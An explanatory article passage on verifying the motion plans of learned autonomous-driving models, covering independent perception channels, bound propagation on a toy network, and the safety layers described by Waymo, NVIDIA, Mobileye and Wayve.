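To check traffic rules, the verifier also needs data on lanes, stop lines, speed limits and priorities. Waymo's vehicles carry detailed maps, which the driving system uses as an input alongside the sensors. Without a stored map, the verifier would have to take this data from the network too.

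### A separate perception channel

A checker can have its own perception software, which builds a list of road users without using the driving network. If this software detects a pedestrian the network missed, the checker can reject the plan.

Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the second channel misses one in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 10 million cases. But if half of the network's misses happen in fog, where the second channel misses one pedestrian in five, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 100,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

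Channels can fail together if they share sensors, training data or a map. Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures shapes and distances with laser light. These sensors have different weaknesses, but a single encoder in Waymo's model fuses their data. If the encoder fails to recognize an unusual object, such as an overturned lorry, good data from all three kinds of sensor may not help.

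An independent check on perception is harder to build for some traffic rules than for collisions. Waymo relies on cameras to read signs and detect the colours of traffic lights. Lidar and radar can confirm that a car is ahead but not that a light is red, so an independent check of the light would need another camera or data transmitted by the light.

The second channel can be simpler than the first. For instance, it could look for lidar points in the ego vehicle's path without classifying them, which might reveal the overturned lorry. But testing only whether the path is free now is not enough. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and a pedestrian 50 metres ahead will step into its path in two seconds. By then the vehicle will be 20 metres away, but it needs 32.6 metres to stop, given a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 m/s². The channel therefore also has to estimate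 speeds, or the checker has to assume that every unclassified object could start moving.

The two channels will sometimes disagree. If the checker accepts an object when either channel reports it, one correct detection is enough, but the false alarms add up. If the first channel reports one nonexistent obstacle per 100 kilometres and the second reports ten, the ego vehicle could brake needlessly up to 11 times over that distance. Requiring both channels to agree would remove most of these false alarms, but then a miss by either channel would hide a real pedestrian from the checker.

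When the channels disagree about a rule, the checker should apply the stricter reading only to the ego vehicle. If one channel reads a speed limit of 30 km/h and the other reads 50, the ego vehicle should keep to 30 but allow for others driving at 50.

### Checking a plan against the network's own detections

Checking the plan against the network's own object list removes the need for a second channel, but one missed object can then make both the plan and the check wrong. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and the network fails to detect a broken-down car until it is 25 metres away. The plan passes verification in every cycle until then, after which only a swerve into a free lane can prevent a collision.

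The check can still catch errors that arise after detection, such as a plan to cross a red light that the network has listed. Sun and colleagues found such errors when they tested Baidu's Apollo software, which broke traffic laws even though it received exact data about its surroundings.

The benefit of the check depends on how often the object is missing from the list when the network plans a collision. If it is missing in 90% of those cases, the check can prevent at most one such collision in ten. Neither of Waymo's two posts on its driving system gives a figure for this.

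A detector for unfamiliar situations could provide some protection by making the vehicle slow down when its object list is doubtful, but it could also miss a problem. NVIDIA is studying whether learned predictions of how a scene will develop can identify the anomalies that require fail-safe behaviour.

### Verifying the network itself

A proof about the network would have to cover all inputs in a stated range. Bound propagation does this by calculating the lowest and highest values each layer can produce, starting from that range.

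Suppose a tiny network receives the gap g to the car ahead in metres and outputs the braking b in m/s²:

- h₁ = max(0, 30 − g)
- h₂ = max(0, 25 − g)
- b = 0.5 · h₁ − 0.25 · h₂

Engineers want to prove that the network brakes at 2 m/s² or more whenever the gap is between 20 and 24 metres.

| Gap | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Lower bound on braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 24 m | 6 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 1.75 m/s² |
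| 20 to 22 m | 8 to 10 | 3 to 5 | 2.75 m/s² |
| 22 to 24 m | 6 to 8 | 1 to 3 | 2.25 m/s² |

The calculation for the whole range fails to prove the requirement because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at 24 metres, with the highest h₂, which occurs at 20 metres, although the gap cannot have both values at once. Splitting the range in two tightens the bounds enough for a proof. Loose bounds can prevent a proof, as over-approximated reachable sets can, but they cannot make a false claim appear proved.

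More precise methods track how h₁ and h₂ depend on the same input. In this example, they find the true minimum of 2.75 m/s² without splitting. But in a large network, the bounds can become looser from layer to layer, and splitting soon takes too much computation. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million cases, and an eight-megapixel colour image has 24 million inputs.

Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would need a precise requirement to verify. "Brake if a pedestrian is in front" refers to the world, but the network receives images, and nobody has a formula that describes every image containing a pedestrian. Engineers can instead prove that the network still brakes when a recorded image changes slightly, such as when each pixel becomes a little brighter or darker. But such a proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian in a different coat.

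Requirements are easier to state for a planner that receives a list of road users, because they can refer directly to gaps and speeds. Mobileye trains its driving policy on simulated road users placed on real road layouts, not on photorealistic images. A proof about such a policy would still not cover errors in perception.

A proof about a network also applies to only one set of trained parameters. Waymo continually retrains its models on data from its fleet, so each new version would need a new proof.

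### What companies run beside their learned models

The companies' public documents describe checks on a learned model's output, not proofs about the model. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that better AI is not enough because even the best models, with trillions of parameters, hallucinate.

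Waymo's driving model proposes trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks each one against physical limits and traffic laws. In August 2026, Waymo called this layer a "hard backstop" and said it was non-negotiable for driverless operation at scale. But Waymo also described the layer as "AI-based", with techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

A learned checker can be compatible with a proof if it can only reject plans. If a conventional verifier must approve every plan before a learned component may object, an unnecessary objection sends the vehicle back to its previous verified plan, and the guarantee remains. The guarantee is lost if the learned component can approve a plan that the verifier would reject. Waymo does not explain in the post which arrangement it uses. Some research systems use a second language model to check the first one's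 decisions, but *SanDRA* classifies none of these systems as formally correct.

It is also unclear how independent Waymo's layer is of the model it checks. According to the company's December 2025 account, the part of the model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The layer therefore appears to get at least some of its information from that model, although it may have other sources.

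In a product brief, NVIDIA (2025) combines an end-to-end model with a conventional stack and safety guardrails. The result is either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". In January 2026, NVIDIA announced this kind of design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where the end-to-end stack does the core driving and a parallel classical stack adds redundancy and safety checks. The CLA's system is level 2 driver assistance, so a human must still supervise it.

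A robotaxi has no driver to take over. Soares writes in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that the new S-Class, designed to support future robotaxi services, will also run end-to-end and classical stacks in parallel. Mercedes-Benz confirms that NVIDIA will supply the full driving software. To provide a guarantee like the one in online verification, the classical stack would need a fallback ready before the vehicle adopts a new plan.

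In June 2026, NVIDIA described the guardrails in its Halos operating system as "deterministic, rule-based functions" designed to behave within defined bounds. These guardrails include automatic emergency braking, collision warnings and lane departure warnings. A deterministic function always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be wrong. A lane departure warning also does not check whether a plan has the vehicle give way at a junction.

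Mobileye keeps sensing, planning and acting separate, with one or more AI models for each. In its *Compound AI* (2025), Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) supplies core safety principles that the models do not have to learn. Mobileye also uses cameras, radar and lidar as independent sources of information. This design gives a checker explicit road users to work with, but the RSS distances are only as accurate as the measured positions and speeds.

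Wayve is a British company that uses end-to-end learning. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that developers cannot simply add data and hope that hallucinations disappear. He wants an end-to-end architecture that is functionally safe and supports a robust safety case for the vehicle's behaviour. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, credits Wayve with a "safety-by-design architecture", but it is unclear from this phrase whether a rule-based checker can stop a plan.

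### Validated or formally verified

Validation gathers evidence, largely through tests, that a system is fit for its purpose. Company documents sometimes describe validation in words that suggest a formal proof. Waymo writes that its layer "verifies" trajectories and that safety should be "proven, not just promised", but its account describes simulation, evaluation and road experience, not a mathematical proof. NVIDIA's "validated" plan has passed the company's guardrails, which does not imply that it avoids a collision under every lawful movement of other road users.

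The testing organization TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's DriveOS 6.0 operating system to ASIL D, the strictest level of the ISO 26262 standard. That standard covers only component failures, so the safety certificate does not cover a network that overlooks a pedestrian while every component works as designed.

In March 2026, TÜV SÜD issued a formal recommendation for Mobileye's safety management system under an EU regulation. Mobileye (2026) reports that the year-long review covered its processes, policies and allocation of safety responsibilities. A well-run safety organization is more likely to find dangerous faults, but the review did not prove that any particular motion plan was safe.

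Waymo's driving record is more direct evidence of safety on the road. In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported a rate of serious-injury crashes less than a tenth that of human drivers. The record includes the effects of missed objects, wrong maps and unlawful drivers, which a proof about a plan has to exclude by assumption. But it is an average over many software versions and does not show how much the validation layer contributed. To show that, Waymo would have to publish how often the layer rejected a plan and how many of the rejected plans would have led to a crash.
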